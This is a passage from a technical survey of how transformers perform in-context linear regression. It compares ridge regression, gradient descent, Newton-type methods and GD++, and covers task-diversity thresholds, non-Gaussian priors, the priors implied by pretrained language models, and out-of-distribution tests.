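Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, bounded how much less accurate early-stopped gradient descent can be than ridge. They studied gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the fraction becomes 1 − exp(−ts), where t is the sum of the step sizes. They paired each t with the ridge parameter λ = 1/t, as in the table, where 5 × 0.2 = 1. With this pairing, the expected squared error of the gradient-flow weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, for any inputs and true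 weights. If the true weights have equal prior variance in every direction and each method uses its best setting, the ratio is at most 1.22.

In practice the gap can be much smaller. In a simulation with isotropic Gaussian inputs, 500 examples and 1,000 dimensions, the ratio between the two best errors was 1.0036. Under a Gaussian prior, the extra error over optimal ridge equals the mean squared distance between the two weight vectors, so an excess of 0.36% means the vectors typically differ by 6% of ridge's root-mean-square error. A study that compares only average errors could easily miss this difference.

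If σ² = τ² = 1, the expected squared error summed over the three directions in the table is 1.5 for ridge and 1.61 for gradient descent. The errors are so close because the shrinkage differs most at s = 4, where OLS is already fairly accurate, so the missing shrinkage adds little error.

Ali and colleagues also proved that, with a small enough step size, every step of gradient descent exactly solves some penalised least-squares problem. The penalty, however, depends on the inputs and is heavier in directions with small eigenvalues. Gradient flow is Bayes-optimal for a Gaussian prior that also changes with the inputs. In the standard in-context experiments, researchers draw the task vector independently of the inputs, so the training loss is lower for ridge than for early stopping, but sometimes only by a fraction of a percent.

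### Why one linear attention layer cannot compute ridge

A single layer of linear attention can take a gradient step but cannot compute the ridge solution. In Mahankali and colleagues' formula, the layer's implied weights are degree-two polynomials in the inputs and labels, and no such polynomial can reproduce the matrix inverse in the ridge weights.

For the prompt (2, 1) → 5, the query (1, 1), and σ² = τ² = 1, the best single layer for prompts with one example in two dimensions predicts 3, and ridge predicts 2.5. If the input becomes ten times longer, (20, 10), with the same label, the layer predicts 30 and ridge predicts 0.30. The ridge prediction approaches zero as the input grows. The layer's prediction is a polynomial in the input, so it cannot do this unless it is zero everywhere. More attention heads do not help, since they only add polynomials of the same degree.

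Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) state the opposite in *Bigger Is Safer*. According to their lemma, a single layer of multi-head linear attention, trained to its optimum, equals ridge regression with the correct λ for any set of examples. Their proof sketch attributes this to earlier work, including that of Ahn and colleagues. But the theorem of Ahn and colleagues gives one preconditioned gradient step, whose preconditioner does not depend on the inputs in the prompt.

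The lemma is therefore wrong as stated, although the two predictors become similar on very long isotropic prompts. Zhang and colleagues report checking by computer the derivations that follow the lemma, but not the lemma itself. Their main result, a bound on how much worse the layer can do when the tasks change, assumes the lemma.

### One gradient step per layer

In the account of von Oswald and colleagues, each layer of linear attention takes one gradient step, so several layers can take several steps. Each layer does this by changing the labels instead of storing weights. After a layer, each example's label entry holds the part of the label that the weights so far do not explain. The query's label entry starts at zero and accumulates the prediction with its sign reversed.

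For the prompt (2, 1) → 5 with the query (1, 1) and η = 0.1, this works as follows:

1. The first gradient step gives the weights (1, 0.5), which predict 2.5 for the example. The layer lowers the example's label from 5 to 2.5 and the query's entry from 0 to −1.5.
2. The next layer takes the same kind of step on the remaining label, 2.5. The label falls to 1.25 and the query's entry to −2.25.
3. Further layers bring the label towards 0 and the query's entry towards −3. Reversing the sign gives 3, the OLS prediction.

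No position in the network holds the weight vector at any stage, so failing to find it with a probe does not rule out gradient descent.

The evidence is strongest for a single layer. The researchers trained on noiseless prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. After they corrected for scale, a layer with weights halfway between the trained and theoretical ones had the same loss as either. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had learned to predict in one pass. When they reduced each update to 75% of its size, the loss fell over 50 applications as it did with gradient descent. This suggests that the layer had learned a reusable update, since a rule that only produced a good final prediction would not be expected to reduce the loss further when repeated.

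Deeper networks did better than the theory predicted. Trained networks with two or five layers had lower errors than two or five plain gradient steps, even with tuned step sizes. A variant called GD++ described them well. In GD++, every layer also changes the inputs, including the query, according to

x ← (I − γXᵀX)x,

where X contains the inputs as they stand at that layer. To match the five-layer network, the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. They could not show that its weights matched GD++, because averaging the trained and theoretical weights now increased the loss. For a network that used one layer twice, the averaging still worked.

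### The evidence for Newton's method

Fu and colleagues argue that transformers with softmax attention are closer to iterative Newton's method. Write S for XᵀX and let M be an estimate of its inverse. Each iteration replaces M with

2M − MSM,

and the current estimate of the weights is MXᵀy. If we multiply out I − (2M − MSM)S, we get (I − MS)², so each iteration squares the error in the inverse. An error of 0.1 along some direction becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001, whereas gradient descent multiplies the error by the same factor at every step. With S + λI in place of S, the iteration converges to ridge instead of OLS.

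Newton's method can make the same predictions as gradient descent in fewer steps. If it starts from M = ηI, its error along a direction after k iterations is (1 − ηs) to the power 2ᵏ, which is exactly the error of gradient descent after 2ᵏ steps. Three Newton iterations therefore make the same predictions as eight gradient steps on every prompt. The match is not exact for the version Fu and colleagues use, which starts from a multiple of S. We can tell the two methods apart by how much progress each layer makes, but not from a single set of predictions.

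To measure that progress, the researchers trained a 12-layer transformer the way Garg and colleagues had. They froze the network and trained a separate output map for each layer, which gave 12 successive predictions for every query. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps whose results had the highest cosine similarity to that layer's results.

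Between layers 3 and 9, the best-matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The best-matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers essentially computed OLS. The steady trend across layers is better evidence than a high cosine similarity at any one layer. It is also hard to reconcile with each layer taking one plain gradient step.

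The result also held for correlated inputs. The researchers gave half the input directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. They chose new directions for every prompt so that the network could not rely on a preconditioner stored in its weights. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge on these prompts. The 12-layer transformer's performance closely matched that of 21 Newton iterations.

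The errors of LSTMs, by contrast, resembled those of online gradient descent. Their average error was also close to that of Newton's method after five iterations, well before that method converges. But when the researchers tested the LSTMs on examples they had already seen, they were more accurate on recent examples than on earlier ones, whereas five Newton iterations were equally accurate on both. The LSTMs' predictions also did not improve from layer to layer. The LSTMs and Newton's method had therefore reached similar average errors through very different procedures.

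### What the Newton comparison leaves open

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. Each position holds an input xᵢ and the product Mxᵢ. Attention computes MSMxᵢ as a sum of the vectors Mxⱼ, each weighted by the dot product of xⱼ and Mxᵢ. The network doesn't need to store M, so its hidden vectors can have length proportional to d instead of d². This agrees with an experiment in 20 dimensions, in which one-head transformers matched OLS with hidden vectors of length 32 or 64 but not with shorter ones.

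But the trained network cannot be following this construction, which allows only four iterations in 12 layers, far fewer than the network appeared to perform. The proof also uses a simpler mechanism than softmax attention and assumes that every position can attend to the whole prompt.

Other fast methods could produce the same trend. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of rules that raise the error to the third, fourth or any higher power in each iteration. Three Newton iterations raise it to the eighth power, so a layer that seems to perform three iterations might instead perform one step of an eighth-order rule. When Giannou and colleagues trained transformers on logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, the networks did better than Newton's method in the early layers. For linear regression,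 performance depended strongly on whether the networks had layer normalisation, which we would not expect if they were running Newton's method or plain gradient descent.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the error from successive gradients, also progressed in step with the transformer's layers. They therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for this curvature. Two methods that need fewer computing resources, conjugate gradients and limited-memory BFGS, converged more slowly than the transformer.

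### A modified gradient descent with the same rate

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that GD++, with suitable parameters, also converges at a second-order rate, so the fast convergence does not require Newton's update rule. GD++ reaches an accuracy of ε in a number of layers proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX to the smallest. The number of steps in Newton's method scales the same way, while plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε).

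The speed comes from the change to the inputs. When a layer replaces every x with (I − γXᵀX)x, an eigenvalue s of XᵀX becomes s(1 − γs)². If γ is one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, this reduces large eigenvalues more than small ones. For the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.25, the ratio κ develops as follows:

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 16 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.001 |

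Each layer roughly halves κ at first, then roughly squares its excess over 1 once κ is close to 1. When all the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a single gradient step finishes the calculation. Changing the inputs does not affect the final prediction, because the query goes through the same transformation and OLS predictions do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Plain gradient descent is slower because it uses the original inputs at every step, so each step adds only one more power of XᵀX to the solution. GD++ multiplies inputs that earlier layers have already multiplied, so the highest power can triple with every layer. In Newton's method, it roughly doubles with every iteration. A stack of attention layers can therefore approximate an inverse quickly, even without the softmax or feed-forward layers.

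Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained networks restricted to the GD++ form, on noiseless prompts with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. In the best of five runs, the loss was 1.8 with one layer, 0.34 with two, 0.019 with three, 0.0001 with four and below 10⁻¹¹ with seven. Through the fifth layer, each added layer reduced the loss by a larger factor than the one before, and the fifth reduced it by a factor of about 870. The sixth and seventh layers reduced it by smaller factors, so the loss did not keep falling at the theoretical rate.

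The same form can also imitate a ridge penalty. When the noise level varied between prompts, seven-layer GD++ networks matched, to three decimals, the loss of ridge with a single tuned λ in all but one of the tested noise ranges. Matching ridge with a positive λ is therefore not evidence that a network inverts a matrix directly.

Fu and colleagues think the GD++ result supports their view, since GD++ approximates the inverse implicitly and converges at a second-order rate. Vladymyrov and colleagues offer it as a plausible explanation for the behaviour that Fu and colleagues observed. Both groups accept that plain gradient descent is too slow. Their remaining disagreement is partly about naming, because GD++ both takes gradient steps on transformed data and corrects for curvature. But GD++ and Newton's method compute different intermediate quantities, which researchers can look for.

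### Measurements that separate the candidates

A researcher can use the network's final predictions to distinguish ridge from OLS and from a few steps of gradient descent if they measure the shrinkage along each eigenvector instead of the average error. To distinguish procedures that have all converged to ridge, the researcher has to look for evidence inside the network.

How quickly predictions improve from layer to layer distinguishes plain gradient descent from Newton's method and GD++. The middle layers are the most useful for this comparison. Fu and colleagues found that convergence slows in the later layers, and suggest that training does little to improve precision once the error is very small. Conclusions about the rate of convergence also depend on the network's numerical precision.

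If a network adds one example at a time, as in the Sherman–Morrison construction, its early layers would predict from the first few examples alone. In gradient descent, Newton's method and GD++, every example contributes from the first step. A researcher could therefore change the label of the last example and record the first layer at which the prediction for the query changes. If it changes only in late layers, the network may be processing the examples in order.

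Newton's method and GD++ are the hardest pair to separate, because both become rapidly more accurate from layer to layer. However, they handle the inputs differently. In GD++, the transformed inputs approach a multiple of S^(−1/2)x, which makes all the eigenvalues equal. In the Newton construction, each position keeps the original x and a second vector that approaches S⁻¹x. For two directions with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25, GD++ would therefore strengthen the weaker direction relative to the stronger one by a factor of 4, and Newton's method by a factor of 16. A researcher could probe the late layers for either vector, but would still need a patching test to show that the network uses it.

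## When ridge regression is not the optimal answer

The argument that ridge regression is Bayes-optimal assumes that every task vector comes from an isotropic Gaussian centred at zero, and that the noise has the same variance in every prompt. Changing either condition usually changes the posterior mean, in which case a perfectly trained network should disagree with ridge.

### Gaussian priors with another centre or shape

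Suppose the task vectors come from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, written w ~ N(m, Σ). Here Σ describes the task vectors, not the inputs. The most probable weights given the examples minimise

|y − Xw|² + σ²(w − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − m).

Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)w = Xᵀy + σ²Σ⁻¹m. The solution is the generalised ridge estimator,

ŵ = m + (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xm).

The estimator starts from m and corrects it using the part of the labels that m does not explain. Along each eigenvector of Σ, the penalty is σ² divided by the prior variance in that direction, so the weights shrink towards m by different amounts in different directions. With m = 0 and Σ = τ²I, the formula becomes ordinary ridge with λ = σ²/τ².

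For the prompt (2, 1) → 5 with σ² = 1 and the query (1, 1), three priors give three different answers:

| Prior mean | Prior variances | Posterior mean weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | (1.67, 0.83) | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | (1.67, 1.33) | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 1 and 4 | (1.11, 2.22) | 3.33 |

In the last row, the second weight is larger than the first because its prior variance is larger, even though the example's second coordinate is smaller than its first.

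The generalised estimator is no harder to compute than ridge. Subtracting Xm from the labels and multiplying every input by Σ^(1/2) turns the problem into ordinary ridge with λ = σ². But the network has to store m and Σ in its weights, because a single prompt does not reveal them.

*Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) studies an extreme case of unequal variances. Its task vectors lie in an r-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space, with variance D/r inside the subspace and zero outside it. If D is 20 and r is 2, a predictor given the subspace can recover the task vector from two noiseless examples, while OLS needs 20.

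Such knowledge helps only if the test tasks resemble the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of a simplified linear attention layer whose training and test tasks can have different covariances. In the paper's 120-dimensional example, the variance of the training tasks falls in equal steps from the strongest direction to the weakest. If the test tasks have the same covariance, the error falls as the number of distinct training tasks grows. If the test tasks lie along directions that match the training tasks badly, more training tasks can raise the error, probably because the layer learns more precisely which directions it can ignore.

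### A finite list of training tasks

Now suppose that researchers draw M task vectors once, w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾, and build every training prompt from one of them. Even if the vectors came from an isotropic Gaussian, the network's training distribution is now the list. The optimal predictor for it is the discrete Bayes estimator, or dMMSE, which averages the listed vectors according to how well each explains the examples:

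ŵ = Σ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − Xw⁽ⁱ⁾|² / 2σ²).

If the list is (2, 0), (0, 3) and (−1, 1), and the prompt is again (2, 1) → 5 with σ² = 1, the listed vectors predict 4, 3 and −1, so their errors are 1, 2 and 6. Their weights in the average are 0.82, 0.18 and about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The resulting estimate is (1.64, 0.55), which predicts 2.18 for the query (1, 1), while ridge predicts 2.5.

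The two predictors differ most at the extremes of prompt length. Before any examples, ridge predicts 0 for every query, while dMMSE uses the average of the list, (1/3, 4/3). On very long prompts from a listed task, both converge to the right vector. But if the true task is (1, 1), which is not on the list, ridge converges to it, while dMMSE converges to the nearest listed vector, (2, 0). With isotropic inputs of variance 1, this leaves dMMSE with an expected squared error of 2, however many examples follow.

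*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) points out that ridge uses only the current prompt, so it does not distinguish a task on the training list from a new one drawn from the same Gaussian. Its expected error is the same for both. A researcher can therefore look for memorised tasks by comparing a network's error on the training tasks with its error on new ones.

### The number of tasks at which networks switch

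Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of pretraining tasks, M, from a handful to about a million. They used 8-dimensional inputs, 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network had 8 layers and hidden vectors of length 128, and they trained it for 500,000 steps with 256 new prompts per step.

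With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely followed dMMSE's on listed tasks and was much higher than ridge's on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved away from dMMSE's and towards ridge's. The predictions of dMMSE also approach ridge's as the list fills the space of tasks, but the network's approached them much more quickly.

To see whether this shift was gradual or sharp, the researchers gave the network more prompts per task while keeping the list of tasks fixed. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra prompts brought the network closer to dMMSE, as one would expect. Above the threshold, they brought it closer to ridge instead. At 32,768 tasks, the network had already seen about 3,900 prompts for each task in the original training run.

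The threshold depends on the network. A smaller network with 4 layers and hidden vectors of length 64 had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding layers or lengthening the hidden vectors raised this threshold, as one would expect if larger networks can memorise more tasks. Lengthening the main network's hidden vectors did not change its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

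With a larger network, the threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to 33,000 in 16 and 66,000 in 32, even though the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in all its linear regression conditions.

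### Close to ridge by missing the optimum

These results look paradoxical because dMMSE minimises the training loss here, so a network that predicts like ridge has a higher training loss than one that predicts like dMMSE.

By matching ridge, the network does well on new tasks but gives up a non-negligible amount of accuracy on the tasks it trained on. Among 32,768 Gaussian task vectors in 8 dimensions, a typical vector's nearest neighbour is roughly 1 away. After 15 examples with a noise variance of 0.25, dMMSE has almost certainly identified the training task, and its error against the noiseless label is close to zero, while ridge's expected squared error is still about 0.3. On a new task, ridge's error is the same, but dMMSE's is roughly 1 because it selects a training vector near the true one.

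The threshold did not move when Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller network for 2 million steps, four times as long, which suggests that stopping training too early does not explain it. Above the threshold, the distance to ridge kept falling throughout training, much as it did for a network that received a new task vector in every prompt.

The network might also have memorised the list imprecisely. To test this, the researchers replaced each listed vector in dMMSE with a small Gaussian around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. At moderate numbers of tasks, the network did better than this blurred version, so imprecise memory alone does not explain its accuracy.

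A better explanation is that training, which adjusts the weights step by step, may settle on a simpler predictor even when a more complicated one would have a lower loss. Ridge is simpler because it only needs to store λ and takes everything else from the prompt. With 32,768 tasks in 8 dimensions, dMMSE has to store 262,144 numbers and compare the prompt with every task vector. The effect of weight decay fits this explanation, since weight decay also favours simpler solutions.

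Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian, which is correct if the prior is the list of training tasks, but the same predictions are nearly Bayes-optimal if the prior is the Gaussian the list was drawn from. In the standard experiments, agreement with ridge mostly shows that training succeeded. Above the threshold, agreement is more informative because a different predictor would have had a lower training loss.

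### Networks that approach ridge and then leave it

For shorter lists, the result can depend on when researchers stop training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained 2-layer networks on a similar task with a noise variance of 0.125. Fully trained networks behaved like dMMSE with up to 128 tasks, like ridge with 362 or more, and somewhere in between with 182 or 256.

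When networks were trained on 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks first fell towards ridge's and then rose to dMMSE's. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge. They recorded every network's predictions on 512 fixed prompts throughout training and used them to plot each network's development as a path. With very few tasks, the paths led directly to dMMSE. As the number of tasks grew, the paths bent further towards ridge on the way.

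Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the posterior over a network's weights, given n training samples, prefers solutions with a low value of

n × loss + c × log n,

where c measures the complexity of a solution. Suppose that ridge has a loss 0.01 higher than dMMSE and a complexity 20 lower. The formula then favours ridge until n reaches about 20,000, because log n grows more slowly than n. If the loss gap is only 0.001, as it might be with a longer list, the switch comes at about 250,000. More tasks also raise the complexity of dMMSE, which delays the switch further.

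The researchers checked both parts of this explanation. As they added tasks, the gap in loss between the two ideal predictors shrank. The estimated complexity of the dMMSE-like networks rose, overtaking that of the ridge-like networks at around the number of tasks where transient ridge began. But the estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which suggests that these networks only partly implemented dMMSE. In addition, the formula describes Bayesian inference over weights, and nobody has shown that ordinary training follows it.

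More seriously, the theory predicts that networks always switch from ridge to dMMSE eventually, but with long lists they never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons and leave the question open.

Related models support parts of this account. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always falls, but the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls when there are many. Gibson and colleagues suggest that networks trained on Markov chains never switch to memorising above a critical number of tasks. With more than about 256 chains, their networks memorised only some of them, and an extrapolation suggests they would memorise none beyond about 5,000.

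The number of tasks at which networks learn ridge varies widely across these studies, so there is no universal threshold. A researcher using ridge as the reference for a finite list of tasks also has to compare the network with dMMSE, preferably at several points in training.

### Tasks from part of a sphere

A training distribution can also be narrow without being a finite list. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew task vectors of length 1 from a spherical cap, the set of all directions within an angle φ of a fixed one. They trained 10-layer networks on prompts of 50 ten-dimensional examples, with φ from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere), and tested them on the whole sphere.

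On noiseless prompts, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks from their own cap. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well in every direction, including directions absent from their training data. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap cannot generalise in this way because it averages vectors from the cap. On long prompts, its estimate approaches the cap vector closest to the true task. With a 120° cap and a true task at 175°, that vector is 55° from the task, so the expected squared error is about 0.85. The networks did better because they had not learned the optimal predictor for their training distribution, as in the experiments with long task lists.

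Here, though, using the general solution adds less error on the training tasks. Ten noiseless examples determine a 10-dimensional task vector exactly, so OLS makes no error on prompts with at least ten examples, whichever cap the task comes from. A prior can help only on shorter prompts, where the specialised networks did better than OLS. For the full sphere, minimum-norm OLS is optimal even on short noiseless prompts, because the vectors that fit the examples form a smaller sphere centred on the minimum-norm solution. OLS is therefore the right reference for this prior as well as for a Gaussian one.

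The 120° figure may also make the generalisation sound more impressive than it is. In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it. But coverage alone cannot explain why the change came at about 120°, because it came at about the same angle in 3 dimensions, where the cap covers only 75% of the sphere. The angle was also the same for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

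Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks between 4 and 2,048, training 480 networks in all. The networks generalised outside the cap only when the cap was wide and there were enough tasks. With too few tasks, they failed even on new tasks from inside the cap.

### The prior implied by a network's predictions

So far, the evidence for a switch from dMMSE to ridge comes from comparing point predictions. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* tests the same claim using whole distributions over task vectors. A Bayes-filtered transformer, like the regression networks above, is one trained on sequences from tasks drawn from a prior.

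As before, the researchers sample task vectors by letting the network extend a prompt with its own labels. Samples from an empty prompt show the prior that the network's predictions imply. For a network trained on 8 tasks, these samples matched the training tasks rather than the Gaussian from which those tasks were drawn. After 8 examples from one of the training tasks, the samples also closely matched the posterior of dMMSE.

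After 8 examples from a new task, the samples matched neither dMMSE's posterior nor ridge's. The researchers do not know whether the network follows some other rule on such prompts or the samples are unreliable. The method assumes that the network's predictions eventually stop depending on the order of the examples, which the researchers could not verify.

Networks trained on more tasks had posteriors further from dMMSE's and closer to ridge's, on both listed and new tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks first approached ridge's posterior and later moved towards dMMSE's. Both the switch and transient ridge therefore appear in the networks' uncertainty as well as in their average predictions.

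### Noise that varies between prompts

Even with an isotropic Gaussian prior for the task vector, no single λ is optimal if the noise level differs between prompts. For each possible noise level σ, the posterior mean is the ridge solution with the λ for that level. If the task vectors have variance 1, the Bayes-optimal weights average these solutions,

ŵ = Σ p(σ | D) (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, summed over the possible values of σ,

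where p(σ | D) is the probability of each noise level given the examples D. The labels now affect the amount of shrinkage, which they never do in ridge with a fixed λ.

For example, suppose in one dimension that σ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and that two prompts each contain the input 1 twice, one with labels 2 and 2 and the other with labels 4 and 0. Both pairs of labels have the same sum, so ridge with any fixed λ makes the same prediction for both prompts. But labels as different as 4 and 0 suggest a lot of noise. The probability that σ is 3 is 31% for the first prompt and 94% for the second, so the optimal prediction for the query 1 is 1.03 for the first prompt and 0.42 for the second.

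Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on such prompts, each with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. They compared the transformers with three versions of ridge: one with a single tuned λ, one that estimates the noise in each prompt from the OLS errors, and one that adds two tuned corrections to that estimate. The table shows how far each method's squared error exceeded that of ridge with the true noise level, which was not available to the methods being compared.

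| Noise standard deviation | Single tuned λ | Estimated noise | Estimated noise with tuned corrections | Linear transformer, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| between 0 and 3 | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| between 0 and 5 | 0.365 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| between 0 and 7 | 0.530 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.222 | 0.051 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
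| 1, 3 or 5 | 0.422 | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.035 |

The transformer did far better than ridge with a single λ. It also did better than the best ridge baseline when the noise varied widely or took only a few values, but slightly worse for noise between 0 and 3.

Vladymyrov and colleagues traced this ability to two operations. A linear attention layer can multiply every label by 1 + a Σyᵢ², where a is a learned number. If a is negative, the layer shrinks its predictions more when the labels are large, as they tend to be in noisy prompts. A layer can also change the inputs so that the next gradient step is smaller when the labels are far from any linear fit. GD++ networks can't perform either operation, which explains why they matched ridge only with a single λ.

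The transformer can beat these three baselines without being optimal, because each baseline uses one value of λ per prompt, whereas the Bayes-optimal predictor averages over the possible noise levels. That average is easy to compute with two or three noise levels, and it would have been a better reference than any of the ridge baselines.

### Pretrained language models

In all these experiments, researchers choose the distribution of tasks, so they can work out the optimal predictor. They cannot do this for a language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows which distribution of regression problems that text implies. Researchers therefore have no σ² or τ² from which to calculate λ.

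*From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, given input-output pairs as text, rivalled standard methods, including linear regression, on both linear and nonlinear problems. Such comparisons measure accuracy and do not show which prior a model's predictions imply.

Experiments with variable names provide more direct evidence about the prior. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 20 scientific datasets with and without the variable names. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The names raised the median R² by 0.34 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. The influence of a prior should fade in this way as data accumulate.

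Ma and colleagues also tested the models on formulas with two inputs, giving both inputs the same value in every example. If the formula is linear, such examples determine only the sum of the two weights. Ridge divides that sum equally, while generalised ridge can divide it unequally if the prior treats the two inputs differently. With neutral descriptions, the models' median answers favoured neither input, which is consistent with ridge and any other method that treats the inputs alike. With meaningful names, the models usually gave each input the role its name implied, and swapping the names tended to reverse the roles.

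The researchers then added examples that contradicted the names. The models' predictions shifted towards the examples as they added more, and a simple Bayesian model predicted this shift well for four of the five models. The strength of the prior differed greatly between models. On a scale from 0 (the names have no effect) to 1 (the model ignores the examples), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04. Even if all these models combine names and examples in a Bayesian way, no single prior describes them all.

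Another way to learn a model's prior is to ask for it. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked two models for a mean and standard deviation for each regression weight and put the answers into the generalised ridge formula. When the variables had no names, Claude Opus 4.7 always gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is the prior behind ordinary ridge with λ = σ². Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave means at or near 0 but standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, a range that implies a λ 4 to 11 times as large.

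With names, the stated means improved predictions clearly on one of the four main benchmarks and slightly on two, but increased the average error on the fourth. Zou and Liu also show how wrong a prior mean can be before it does harm. When XᵀX = nI, a mean that misses the true weight by δ gives an expected error no higher than that of OLS as long as n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ². With τ² = 1 and σ² = 10, a mean that is off by 2 helps only with fewer than five examples, while one that is off by 1 helps with any number.

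The prior a model states may also differ from the one its numerical predictions reflect. Zou and Liu found that the models' stated uncertainty was unreliable, with intervals that contained the true weights anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time. To find the λ that best describes a language model's predictions, a researcher would have to recover the implied weights from its answers to many queries. The researcher would then have to test that λ on prompts with other lengths and noise levels, and it might no longer fit once the inputs have names.

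## Testing prompts outside the training distribution

The ridge formula works for any inputs and labels, so researchers can give a network prompts unlike its training data and still know what ridge or OLS would predict.

### Properties that hold for every prompt

The ridge weights, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, are linear in the labels, so multiplying every label by ten multiplies the prediction by ten. For the query (1, 1) and λ = 1, the prompt (2, 1) → 5 gives a prediction of 2.5, and the prompt (2, 1) → 50 gives 25. Reordering the examples doesn't change the prediction, because XᵀX and Xᵀy are sums over the examples. Neither does rotating all the inputs and the query together, because the dual formula uses only their dot products.

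These tests don't require a value for λ. A network that fails one of them differs from OLS and from ridge with any fixed λ. The reordering test even gives a minimum distance. Suppose that a network predicts 2.4 for one order of two examples and 2.6 for the other. Ridge makes the same prediction r for both orders, so the mean squared difference between the network and ridge is

(variance over orders) + (average over orders − r)².

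The first term is 0.01, so the difference is at least 0.01 whatever r is.

A different kind of test scales the inputs. If the labels are w·x, they grow with the inputs, and the OLS weights stay the same. The ridge weights change as if λ had been divided by the square of the scaling factor. With λ = 1, the ridge weights are 83% of the OLS weights for the single example (2, 1) → 5, but 99.8% for (20, 10) → 50.

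The label test also has an exception when the noise level varies between prompts. Larger labels then suggest more noise, so the Bayes-optimal predictor shrinks its estimate more. In the earlier example with a noise standard deviation of 1 or 3, the optimal prediction is 1.03 for two labels of 2, but for two labels of 20 it is 3.64 instead of 10.3. The test is therefore valid only for networks trained with a single noise level or no noise.

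### Shifts that a trained network can handle

Garg and colleagues trained their 20-dimensional network only on isotropic, noiseless prompts, then tested it on several other kinds. In one test, all the example inputs in a prompt had the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates, while the query could have any pattern. A method that relied on nearby examples would do badly on this test. The network's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. These errors are small but about three and seven times as large, respectively, as those on ordinary prompts, while OLS makes no error on either kind of prompt.

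When the researchers added noise to the labels, the network followed OLS closely except on prompts with about 20 examples, the number of input dimensions. Its error still peaked, as the error of OLS does. Ridge would have done better, but the network had been trained only on labels without noise.

The network did worse on strongly correlated inputs. The researchers made the input variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i², with new random directions for each prompt. The network matched OLS up to about ten examples, but then its error stopped falling. The ten directions with the least variance carry only 3% of the total, so the network probably had trouble with small eigenvalues of XᵀX.

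The network also tolerated moderate changes of scale. With 40 examples, doubling the task vector raised the network's error from 0.0006 to 0.0016, but tripling it raised the error to 0.028. For any method that is linear in the labels, tripling them multiplies the squared error by nine, which would give only 0.005. Scaling the inputs raised the error more, to 0.043 at twice the usual size and 0.58 at three times.

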